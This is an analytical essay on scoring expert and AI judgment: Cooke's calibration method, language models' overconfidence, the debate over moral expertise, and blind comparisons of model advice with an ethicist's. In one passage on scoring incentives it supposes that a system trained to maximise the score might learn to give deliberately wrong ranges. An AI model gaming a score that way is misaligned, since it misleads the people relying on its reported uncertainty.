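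The expert is equally overconfident in both cases, with 90 per cent ranges that miss the truth 40 per cent of the time. With ten questions they pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, and with twenty they fail badly. A pass on a small set of questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. The expert passes with ten questions partly because Cooke's test checks for any mismatch across the four bins. They would have failed a test that only counted misses, because Colson and Cooke put the chance of four or more misses in ten questions at 0.01 for someone whose 90 per cent ranges are accurate.

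The dependence on N could also distort a comparison between people and an AI, because a model can quickly answer hundreds of questions. Suppose the true answer falls outside a model's 90 per cent ranges 16 per cent of the time, equally often above and below. That is much better than the expert above, but on 400 questions the model would score about 0.003. Cooke's remedy keeps each judge's shares but calculates both scores with the smaller number of questions. With N set to ten, the model would score 0.95.

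Statistical accuracy alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and usually extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of that interval, the expert's score for the question is the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over the four bins. The information score is the average over all questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100 dangerous cases per 1,000, an expert who answers 10, 20 and 50 scores 0.71, and one who answers 5, 25 and 70 scores 0.28.

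The two scores, C for statistical accuracy and Inf for information, combine into a weight:

w = C × Inf if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them in a linear pool. To choose the cut-off α, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the pool the highest product of C and Inf. Some cut-off is necessary for the rule to be "proper" in the long run, meaning that experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. A variant recalculates the information score for each question, so that experts who give a wide range on one question have less influence on that question.

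Accuracy usually decides the weights. Colson and Cooke note that information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. They describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, and the expert who gave the most informative answers on the target questions scored lowest. Only two experts received any weight. Their scores for accuracy and information combined were 0.124 and 0.068, which gave them weights of 65 and 35 per cent. The pool of these two had an accuracy score of 0.93. An equally weighted pool of all nine scored 0.04, and its 90 per cent ranges were a third wider on average.

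### The case against equal weights

The Great Lakes result overstates the method's performance, because the analysts used the same 13 questions to choose the weights and to test them. When tested this way, performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 31 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage holds on other questions. According to Cooke's (2008) reply, Clemen believed there was no significant difference between the two weightings outside the calibration questions.

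The ideal check would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become available. Colson and Cooke say they did in only two of 45 older studies. Researchers therefore hold back some of the calibration questions, set the weights with the rest, and score the pool on the ones they held back. An early version held back one question at a time. Cooke objected that this was biased against performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the pool is then scored on that same question.

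Cooke and colleagues instead set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions. With ten calibration questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for the test, and the team averaged the results over all 45. Performance weighting did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be less than one in five million.

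That is strong evidence of a difference. On the held-back questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Performance weighting still did better overall because its narrower ranges more than made up for its slightly lower accuracy.

Performance weighting also improved the best guesses, though the headline figure overstates the gain. Across the 49 studies, the plain average of the experts' medians was about 1.6 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted pool. Much of that difference came from pooling the experts' whole distributions before taking the median, since doing this with equal weights lowers the ratio to about 1.2. The comparison also used the same questions that determined the weights.

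Cooke and colleagues tested whether high scorers were simply lucky with the questions, which would be an argument for weighting experts equally. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times per study, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of the real experts' answers. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if the scores were just luck.

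Cooke and colleagues conclude that refuting the luck hypothesis also refutes equal weighting. This goes too far, because experts can differ in skill even if ten or fifteen questions are too few to show who is best. In one of their own examples, a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, they calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

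Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, are more cautious about the benefits. They applied the classical model to 58 experts in eight groups who had forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's accuracy score was 0.36 with equal weights, and none of the performance-weighted versions improved on it. Performance weighting again helped by narrowing the ranges, but it made some groups' best guesses less accurate than a middling expert's. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed in future studies.

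They also show how sensitive the accuracy score is to small changes. With 13 questions, the highest possible score is 0.93, which an expert gets if the true values fall into the four bins 1, 6, 5 and 1 times. If one more value falls outside the expert's range, making the counts 2, 5, 5 and 1, the score drops to 0.53. In another example, an expert's median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. An exact hit counts as falling in the second bin, so the counts could be 1, 9, 0 and 0, which fails the test. Cooke would answer that the score is meant for probability distributions, not best guesses. That is fair if the analyst needs the whole distribution, but a panel that only has to say whether a risk exceeds 1 in 50 may care more about the best guess.

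Clemen also asked whether the rule encourages experts to be honest about each variable. It does so only in the long run, and ten questions are too few for that. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the median, scores 0.55, but would score 0.68 with exactly one miss. They could therefore raise their score by giving one range they know to be wrong. An expert might hesitate to do this, but a system trained to maximise the score might well learn to do it.

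Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default when nobody has the time or data to write calibration questions. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef whose answers would arrive within three to six months, even though the reef is heavily monitored. They see the main benefit of the classical model as evidence that the final pool deserves trust, whichever weights it uses. A researcher comparing an AI with experts needs that evidence more than the weights, because an AI that disagrees with an overconfident panel may well be right.

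### When the questions share a surprise

Cooke's chi-squared test assumes that the calibration questions are independent, but they often are not. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If 2016 was an unusually violent year everywhere, a well-calibrated expert could be wrong about all eight for the same reason, and the test would count these as eight separate failures.

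*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) proposes a correction. The analyst estimates how strongly the questions tend to surprise experts together and converts that estimate into a "design effect", δ. The simplest version calculates the score with N/δ questions instead of N. If the design effect is 2, the twenty questions in the earlier example count as ten, and the expert's score goes back up from 0.006 to 0.10.

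A fair test would give 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts a score below 0.05. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, Cooke's original score fell below 0.05 for 14 per cent of these experts with ten questions and for 68 per cent with 100. A more elaborate version of the correction reduced both figures to about 9 per cent. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions, so adding more of the same sort doesn't solve the problem.

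The correction raises experts' scores, but most still do badly. In 45 published studies, 75 per cent of the experts scored below 0.05 on the original test. If the design effect were 2 in every study, the figure would be 52.5 per cent. For three studies, on political violence, terrorism and the oil market, Calleo estimated the design effect from the data and found that sets of 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

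Conclusions about individual experts are less certain. One expert in the terrorism study had an original score of 0.015 and a corrected score of 0.079, but other reasonable ways of modelling the links between questions gave 0.043 and 0.017. This is because we cannot fully separate a surprise that affected several questions from a bias the expert applies to every question using a single set of answers.

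Fairer scores also didn't improve forecasts in the simulations, where the corrected weights did about as well on new questions as the original ones, or slightly worse. The cut-off mattered more. Without one, performance weights reduced the forecasting error by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. With a cut-off chosen in Cooke's way, which left almost all the weight on one or two experts, the improvement was small or absent. These experts were artificial, so the result doesn't overturn the 49 real studies, but it is a reason to be wary of discarding most of a panel.

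### Language models as experts

An analyst can also ask a language model calibration questions, provided the answers weren't in its training data. Colson and Cooke recommend taking questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data or new breakdowns of existing data so that experts can't look up the answers, and these sources also suit models.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from new breakdowns of raw data, so the models could not simply recall a published figure. Each model gave a best estimate and a range that should have had a 95 per cent chance of containing the true answer.

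The models' ranges contained the true value between 9 and 44 per cent of the time. Larger models did better, with about 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving a model more time to reason did not consistently help. For questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18 per cent, while the median true figure was 40 per cent, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model to judge how common a medical problem is. The models are about a year old, and since larger models did better, current ones may well be less overconfident.

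Hobor and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so their results cannot show whether the models are worse than people. Most of the specialists in Cooke's data were also overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to ask models and experts for the same percentiles on the same questions and calculate both scores with the same N.

One practical advantage of models is that their overconfidence is easy to measure and correct. Hobor and colleagues did this with conformal prediction. They took 30 per cent of a model's answers and divided the error in each best estimate by the width of the range the model had given. They then found the number that about 95 per cent of these ratios did not exceed. For each remaining question, they multiplied the width of the model's range by this number and extended the corrected range that far on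 either side of the best estimate. For example, if the multiplier is 1.8 and a model estimates that 20 patients in 1,000 are in danger, with a range from 15 to 25, the corrected range extends 18 in each direction, from 2 to 38. For most combinations of model and subject, the corrected ranges contained the truth close to 95 per cent of the time.

The corrected range reflects the uncertainty more accurately but is less useful. If the assistant should press the user whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 50, or 20 in 1,000, a range from 2 to 38 in 1,000 doesn't show whether it should. The correction also works only if the new questions resemble the ones the analyst used to measure the errors. Giving the models web access didn't remove the need for correction. In a small trial, searching increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140 per cent and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77 per cent.

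Performance weighting can also combine several models into a panel. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested this on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model gave a probability for every possible answer. Zheng and Zhang call their method Cooke weighting, but it replaces Cooke's two scores with one, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. A model's weight is proportional to the exponential of that average, so a model that typically gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 gets twice the weight of one that typically gives it 0.4. They calculated the weights from a fifth of the questions in each subject and tested the method on the rest.

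Every method of combining three similarly strong models was right about 94 per cent of the time on MMLU. The methods differed more on MMLU-Pro, where the panel had seven models of mixed ability. In the table, a confident mistake is a wrong answer that the model or panel gave a probability above 0.7.

| | Correct answers (%) | Confident mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Best single model** | 87.97 | 3.29 |
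| **Majority vote** | 84.22 | 4.97 |
| **Equal weights** | 83.81 | 1.76 |
| **Performance weights** | 87.78 | 1.82 |

The weights kept the weaker models from making the panel worse. The panel still got no more answers right than its best member, but it made confident mistakes about half as often. For someone drafting medical guidance, that could be worth the cost of running seven models. However, the weights may not carry over to medical guidance, because exam questions test settled knowledge and a panel judging a new clause has to consider questions that nobody has settled.

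### From calibrated facts to values

Suppose a model does as well as a good expert panel on calibration questions about how often various symptoms signal danger. This is a reason to trust the factual part of its clause on reluctant users. It is a reason to trust the rest of the clause only if those who judge uncertain facts well are also better at weighing users' safety against their wish to be left alone.

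The assumption has some basis, because people's value judgments often rest on factual beliefs. A doctor may want the assistant to press users only because the doctor overestimates how many of them will listen, and calibration questions could expose that error. If learning the correct figure changes the doctor's recommendation, the problem was factual. But if the doctor still makes the same recommendation, the calibration score provides no further information about it.

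Skill does not even transfer reliably from one factual task to another. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict how well experts will do in their own field. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. Both tasks involve probabilities in the expert's own subject, so they are much closer to each other than either is to deciding how much risk justifies nagging somebody.

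Cooke's method can't test the assumption, because the right threshold has no agreed true value that could be placed in one of the four bins. A researcher could test it indirectly by checking whether the experts with high accuracy scores also apply their thresholds more consistently, or defend them better against objections. If they do, that would be some reason to give their values more weight. If they merely had higher or lower thresholds than their colleagues, that would not show who was right. Research on the classical model doesn't include such a test. Colson and Cooke mention that experts can also provide preferences, but set these aside to focus on quantities.

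Without that evidence, it would be a mistake to apply performance weights to a panel's values. In 15 of the 33 studies, the fixed-weight version of the method gave one expert all the weight. This can be harmless for a factual estimate, and Cooke explains that the experts given no weight often have nothing to add to what a smaller group has already said. It is not harmless for values, because an expert who wants the assistant to press only above a risk of 1 in 50 does not represent a colleague who would press above 1 in 1,000.

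Calibration scores can justify giving some experts' factual estimates more weight, but they don't help the panel choose a threshold. The two experts who put the danger at 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 gave an equally weighted linear pool of about 1 in 36. If the first expert does so much better on the calibration questions that they receive all the weight, the estimate falls to 1 in 200. The assistant should then leave the user alone instead of pressing if the threshold is 1 in 50, but it should still press if the threshold is 1 in 1,000.

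## Moral expertise, and blind ratings of moral advice

Somebody still has to choose between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000. If some people make such choices better than others, they belong on the panel, and a researcher should compare an AI's draft with what they write. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether such people exist. Researchers who test AI have mostly avoided the argument by showing readers moral advice without saying who wrote it and asking which advice they prefer.

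### Singer's case for moral experts

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer published a short article called "Moral Experts". Singer (2024) recalls that it challenged a view held by C. D. Broad, that telling people what they ought to do is no part of a moral philosopher's job. The argument, which Singer repeats in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, runs roughly like this:

1. Reaching a sound moral conclusion takes several steps. You have to gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and watch out for your own bias. (Singer's example of bias is a person who likes meat deciding whether it is wrong to eat it.)
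2. None of these steps is easy.
3. People who know moral concepts and arguments well, and who have plenty of time to gather information and think, will do better at them than people who don't.
4. Such people will therefore reach sound conclusions more often, so moral expertise is possible.
5. Moral philosophers have the training, and their job gives them the time.

The first four steps are hard to deny, since it would be strange if time, information and practice in argument made no difference. The fifth is less secure. A philosopher has time to find out how often chest pain is dangerous, but a cardiologist already knows. The argument therefore supports a mixed panel at least as well as a panel of philosophers.

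The first step also doesn't settle which basic moral position the expert should combine with the facts. Two philosophers who both reason carefully may disagree about whether the assistant should press a reluctant user or leave them alone, because one starts from the user's long-term health and the other from the user's right to decide. Singer makes a good case that some people are experts at working out what a moral position implies, but the case that anyone is an expert at choosing the position is much weaker.

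### No independent check

The best-known argument on the other side, from the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath, is that we can't check moral expertise independently, as we can expertise in other fields. Someone who knows no meteorology can still tell a good weather forecaster from a bad one by waiting to see whether it rains. But to find out whether someone is reliable about when to override a patient's wishes, we would have to compare their answers with the right ones, which we can identify only through our own moral judgments, and the other person may dispute those. McGrath concludes that on controversial moral questions we have no reason to think we are less likely to be wrong than the people who disagree with us. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) summarises her position this way before criticising it.

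The argument fits how people behave. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* observes that deferring to experts is normal in most fields but looks suspicious in morality. It attributes this suspicion to the thought that the supposed expert is no better placed to judge than oneself.

Singh also points out that we would expect experts to converge, but moral philosophers still disagree about general theories and about particular questions such as abortion. This disagreement limits how accurate they can be as a group. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and philosophers split 60 to 40 on it, at most 60 per cent of them are right, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

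This doesn't rule out expertise on other questions, since doctors also disagree about hard cases but agree on a great deal. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects both the argument from disagreement and the argument that nobody can identify the experts. His own reason for denying that philosophers are moral experts is that moral theories ultimately rest on a common-sense morality that ordinary people already know how to use.

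*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. The ethicist scored possible responses to each case on four duties and then said which response was right. Because the program needed one definite answer per case, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. The paper argues that MedEthEx could only approximate the advice of the one ethicist who had trained it.

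### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Singer's third step implies that trained people are better at avoiding bias. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this implication in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same hypothetical cases in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. That is more troubling, because a specification consists largely of general principles.

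Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a framing test. In the standard version, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will save 200 of them for certain. The programme attracts much less support when it is described as one under which 400 people will die. The philosophers were no less susceptible to this framing effect than other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they had a stable opinion or expertise on that specific issue did no better.

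These results undermine the claim that training protects people from bias. They are weaker evidence about a panel that discusses its cases, because the participants answered alone and the cases were puzzles known for producing conflicting intuitions. They also don't show that philosophers are bad at building arguments or spotting flaws in them. But anyone who uses ethicists as a reference should at least vary the order of the test cases. They should also describe some risks both ways, for instance as "1 in 50 will be in danger" and "49 in 50 will be fine". An AI's draft can't be expected to match a panellist's rating if that rating changes when only the wording changes.

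### Settled cases as calibration questions

McGrath's objection would be much weaker if some moral questions had known answers. An analyst could then weight judges by their scores on those questions, as Cooke's classical model does with factual questions. Sherman argues that such questions exist. On marriage equality and gender equality, Sherman says, supporters can now see themselves as less likely to be wrong than their opponents. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call moral ground truth unattainable in general but make an exception for "extreme cases".

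Extreme cases make poor calibration questions, though, because the experts already know the answers. Every panellist will say that slavery was wrong, and so will any current language model. If all nine panellists and the AI get 20 out of 20, the scores don't distinguish between them. Even on equally easy cases, 20 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of almost 14 per cent, and they don't show how well someone would judge a case in which two decent considerations conflict.

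Questions that society settled recently would separate people better, but only because some people still reject the accepted answer. A panellist who opposes marriage equality would get a low score and could fairly complain that the test measures agreement with whoever wrote it. Nobody can test whether a living philosopher, or a model trained on history books, would have condemned slavery when most educated people defended it, though the result would be informative.

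Settled cases are still useful as a minimum standard, because a specification that gets one wrong has a serious fault, whoever wrote it. These cases are also harder when the morally decisive fact is easy to miss. Suppose a user asks a long series of questions about managing a parent's bank account and mentions in passing that the parent thinks the money is still there. Hardly anyone who noticed that remark would dispute its importance, so the case is settled, but a judge could still miss it. A test made of such cases would measure only how well experts and models notice morally important facts. That is one part of moral judgment, but they could differ on it.

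### GPT-4 against the Ethicist

Even if nobody can certify moral experts in advance, readers may be able to recognise good moral advice. The comparative Moral Turing Test is based on this idea. A judge decides whether a machine's answers or a person's are more moral, and the machine passes if its answers do at least as well. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by undergraduates, who are not a demanding comparison group.

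*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice from the two on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. Dillion and colleagues describe the model's advice as only "slightly" ahead on those four qualities. In a separate study with 501 people, GPT-3.5's explanations also had a small advantage over those written by ordinary Americans.

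A slight advantage over a professional ethicist would still be remarkable if the ratings measured the quality of the advice. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that they do. He says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that someone who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. On this view, researchers need to test how well the raters judge advice.

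A team at the Wharton School addressed part of this objection by recruiting better-qualified readers. The study first appeared as a working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), and the full results are in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026). The team used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, all published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have seen his answers. Meincke and colleagues note that some of the dilemmas in the GPT-4o study may have been in that model's training data. The team also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that the two sets of advice would sound alike. The readers were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and the 17 members of an expert panel of academics and clergy who responded.

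Some readers saw one piece of advice at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was more than about a quarter of a point worse. Other readers saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. The intervals in the table are converted from the odds in the published analysis.

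| | Chose GPT-4's advice (%) | 95 per cent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Online participants** | 59.6 | 53 to 67 |
| **MBA students** | 51.3 | 43 to 60 |
| **Academics and clergy** | 55.5 | 34 to 75 |

Only the online participants clearly preferred the model. Meincke and colleagues say they established that human experts judge the two sources equally valuable, but only 11 experts made these choices, and six gave ratings in the other part of the study. The interval for the share of choices favouring GPT-4 runs from 34 to 75 per cent, so experts could prefer Appiah two times out of three or GPT-4 three times out of four.

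Even a much larger panel would have compared GPT-4 with only one columnist, Appiah. He was also writing for newspaper readers, who want to enjoy the column as well as learn from it.

### What the label does

The 2026 paper also tested how knowing the source affects readers' choices. In this experiment, 642 people recruited online were assigned to three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4 per cent of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice with their sources labelled and picked GPT-4's 46.8 per cent of the time. The third group read the advice without labels and picked GPT-4's 53.7 per cent of the time.

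Meincke and colleagues interpret the jump from 27 to 47 per cent as people losing their aversion to AI once they see how good its advice is. This may be right, but the groups also answered different questions. The first group said whose advice they would want, and the others said which piece of advice was more useful. Someone could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to talk to a human. The comparison between the second and third groups doesn't have this problem, because only the labels differed.

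Those labels affected the ratings more than the authorship did. With the sources hidden, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which was not a significant difference. With the sources visible, Appiah's scored 0.28 points higher. The labels therefore shifted the gap by about 0.4 points, several times the difference found with the sources hidden. A researcher who compares an AI-drafted specification with an expert one has to hide the source, or the result will mostly reflect what people think of AI.

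Raters in a "blind" study usually aren't told the source of the advice, but some of them guess it anyway. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters judged answers to 50 Reddit posts seeking advice. For each post, two answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two were highly rated Reddit comments. The raters preferred the models' advice, even though they marked it as AI-written far more often than the human comments. Participants in Dillion and colleagues' studies also often identified the AI.

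The same experts rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5, its successor, on almost every quality except sycophancy. If GPT-5 is the better reasoner, the ratings also reflect something besides reasoning, perhaps warmth or ease of reading.

### Substance and style

Style is the most obvious possible explanation for the model's advantage in the ratings. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, and that this could explain only part of its advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes a stronger claim in its title about their earlier result. When the Wharton team made the styles similar, the model's advantage nearly disappeared. That fits the stylistic explanation, although the Wharton study also used a different model and different dilemmas.

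Even matching styles doesn't completely solve the problem. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. Aharoni and colleagues also worry that people may accept bad advice from a model that can talk convincingly about morality without regard for whether what it says is true.

Readers did sometimes notice substance. In four of the 20 Wharton dilemmas, people who read the AI's advice were less keen on the AI than the first group, who had read none. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and one was about moving unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had stayed abstract. Vagueness is a serious fault in a specification, so it is encouraging that untrained readers can detect it.

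Someone who reads a single answer will miss other faults, such as advice that changes with the wording of the question. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that in 2023 ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the question was worded. Either answer might have earned a good rating on its own. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* covers later work on several models, which favoured inaction even more than people do. The models were also biased towards either "yes" or "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

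### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, as co-author Joshua May explains in UAB Reporter (2026). The ratings measure performance but not competence. A model could perform well by reproducing patterns in its training data, which the paper calls the "facsimile problem", according to Techedt's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*.

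The proposed remedy is to change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are hiding a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent adviser changes its answer for the party but not for the day. The cases also have to be new, because models have been trained on the standard ones and the commentary on them. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

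The distinction matters less for a finished specification than for an adviser, because people can inspect each clause and accept it on its merits, even if the model that wrote it was only imitating good clauses. It matters more where the specification has to cover cases nobody has inspected, because a model that has copied the form of a principle may have left out the consideration that makes it work.

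Few studies test for this. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a supposed ground truth. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis for its verdict. Almost all the papers used cases in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues consider 99 per cent of the work.

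One proposal is to ask whether a model is reasonable, instead of whether it is right. A reasonable judge stays within an acceptable range of verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. An analyst could hold a panel of ethicists to the same standard, so it is a fairer basis for comparing the two than a "correct" answer supplied by one side.

### Finding what matters in a messy case

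Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested moral judgment on cases where nobody had picked out the relevant facts in advance. They divided it into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion and recognising what further information would help. Six models and a group of laypeople did all five tasks for 12 cases from published research. Another 590 laypeople then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

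No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and several did better. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, where the estimates imply that it would beat the human answer about 58 per cent of the time.

For a second experiment, the team wrote 12 new cases, removed the morally loaded words and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst and would beat a layperson only about 41 per cent of the time. The models and laypeople were about equally good at explaining and concluding.

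The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. For each case, Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. The readers were mostly North American in the first experiment and mostly British in the second, which might also account for some of the change. The models date from early 2025 or before. The result is mainly a warning about test design. If tidy cases can reverse the ranking of people and models, a specification that does well on them may not work in real conversations.

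The second experiment also included professional philosophers, but lay readers rated the philosophers' answers no better than laypeople's on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues take this as a sign that their lay sample reasoned about as well as professionals. But the results would look the same if the philosophers' answers were better in ways that laypeople don't recognise. Anyone who uses lay ratings to compare AI with experts faces this problem, because a tie can mean that the AI is as good as the experts or that the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones.

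The raters' agreement with one another doesn't settle the matter. On average, 73 per cent of them sided with the majority in each comparison, but with only eight or nine raters per comparison, about 64 per cent would have done so if they had all chosen at random. The raters shared some standard, though not a very strong one, and it may have been a preference for clear writing.

### Rubrics by philosophers and by models

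Instead of relying on lay readers, researchers can have philosophers write rubrics in advance that list what a good answer should contain. MoReBench does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas, and strong models typically satisfy only 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores understate the models' ability, because listing everything worth considering is a different task from writing a single answer. They therefore asked the models to write rubrics too, which allows an unusually direct comparison between AI-drafted and expert guidance.

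On 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. They also included points the philosophers had omitted. In a set of 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 2.26 considerations that only a model had listed for every one that only a philosopher had listed.

The 89 per cent is less impressive given that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge. The result could equally mean that the test is easy to pass, since a long list of sensible, general points will cover most of what a philosopher might say. The figure would be easier to interpret if we knew how much of one philosopher's rubric another philosopher's rubric would capture.

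By far the largest group of extra considerations concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting steps that someone could act on. Without that group, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.6. The philosophers' unique points more often concerned general duties or the consequences of the particular case, such as the effect on somebody's career. It seems the models added more advice on how to write a good answer, while the philosophers added more detail about what was at stake.

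Zhu and Lazar then checked the wording of the philosophers' criteria against MoReBench's own instructions, under which a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without being tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

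This is a large effect from wording alone, and it should worry anyone who relies on a single expert rubric. It doesn't show that the higher score is right, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy and two of the models being graded had just rewritten the test. Some of the original criteria were badly written, with two demands in one sentence. Others may have been specific because the philosopher had seen exactly what mattered in the case, and a rewrite that loses this insight makes the rubric fairer but less expert. Philosophers who didn't write the originals could review a sample of the changes and judge whether each one fixed bad wording or removed an insight. Zhu and Lazar also limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas, so it doesn't contradict the finding that models can miss what matters in a messy case.

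### Two constitutions in front of lay readers

These studies all concern advice on single cases, whereas Bell and colleagues asked lay readers to judge whole specifications. The researchers had a model write two constitutions of ten principles each. One came from inverse constitutional AI, which uses only people's choices. In the other, which they call grounded, half the principles came from people's choices together with their written reasons, and half came from general statements about how AI should behave.

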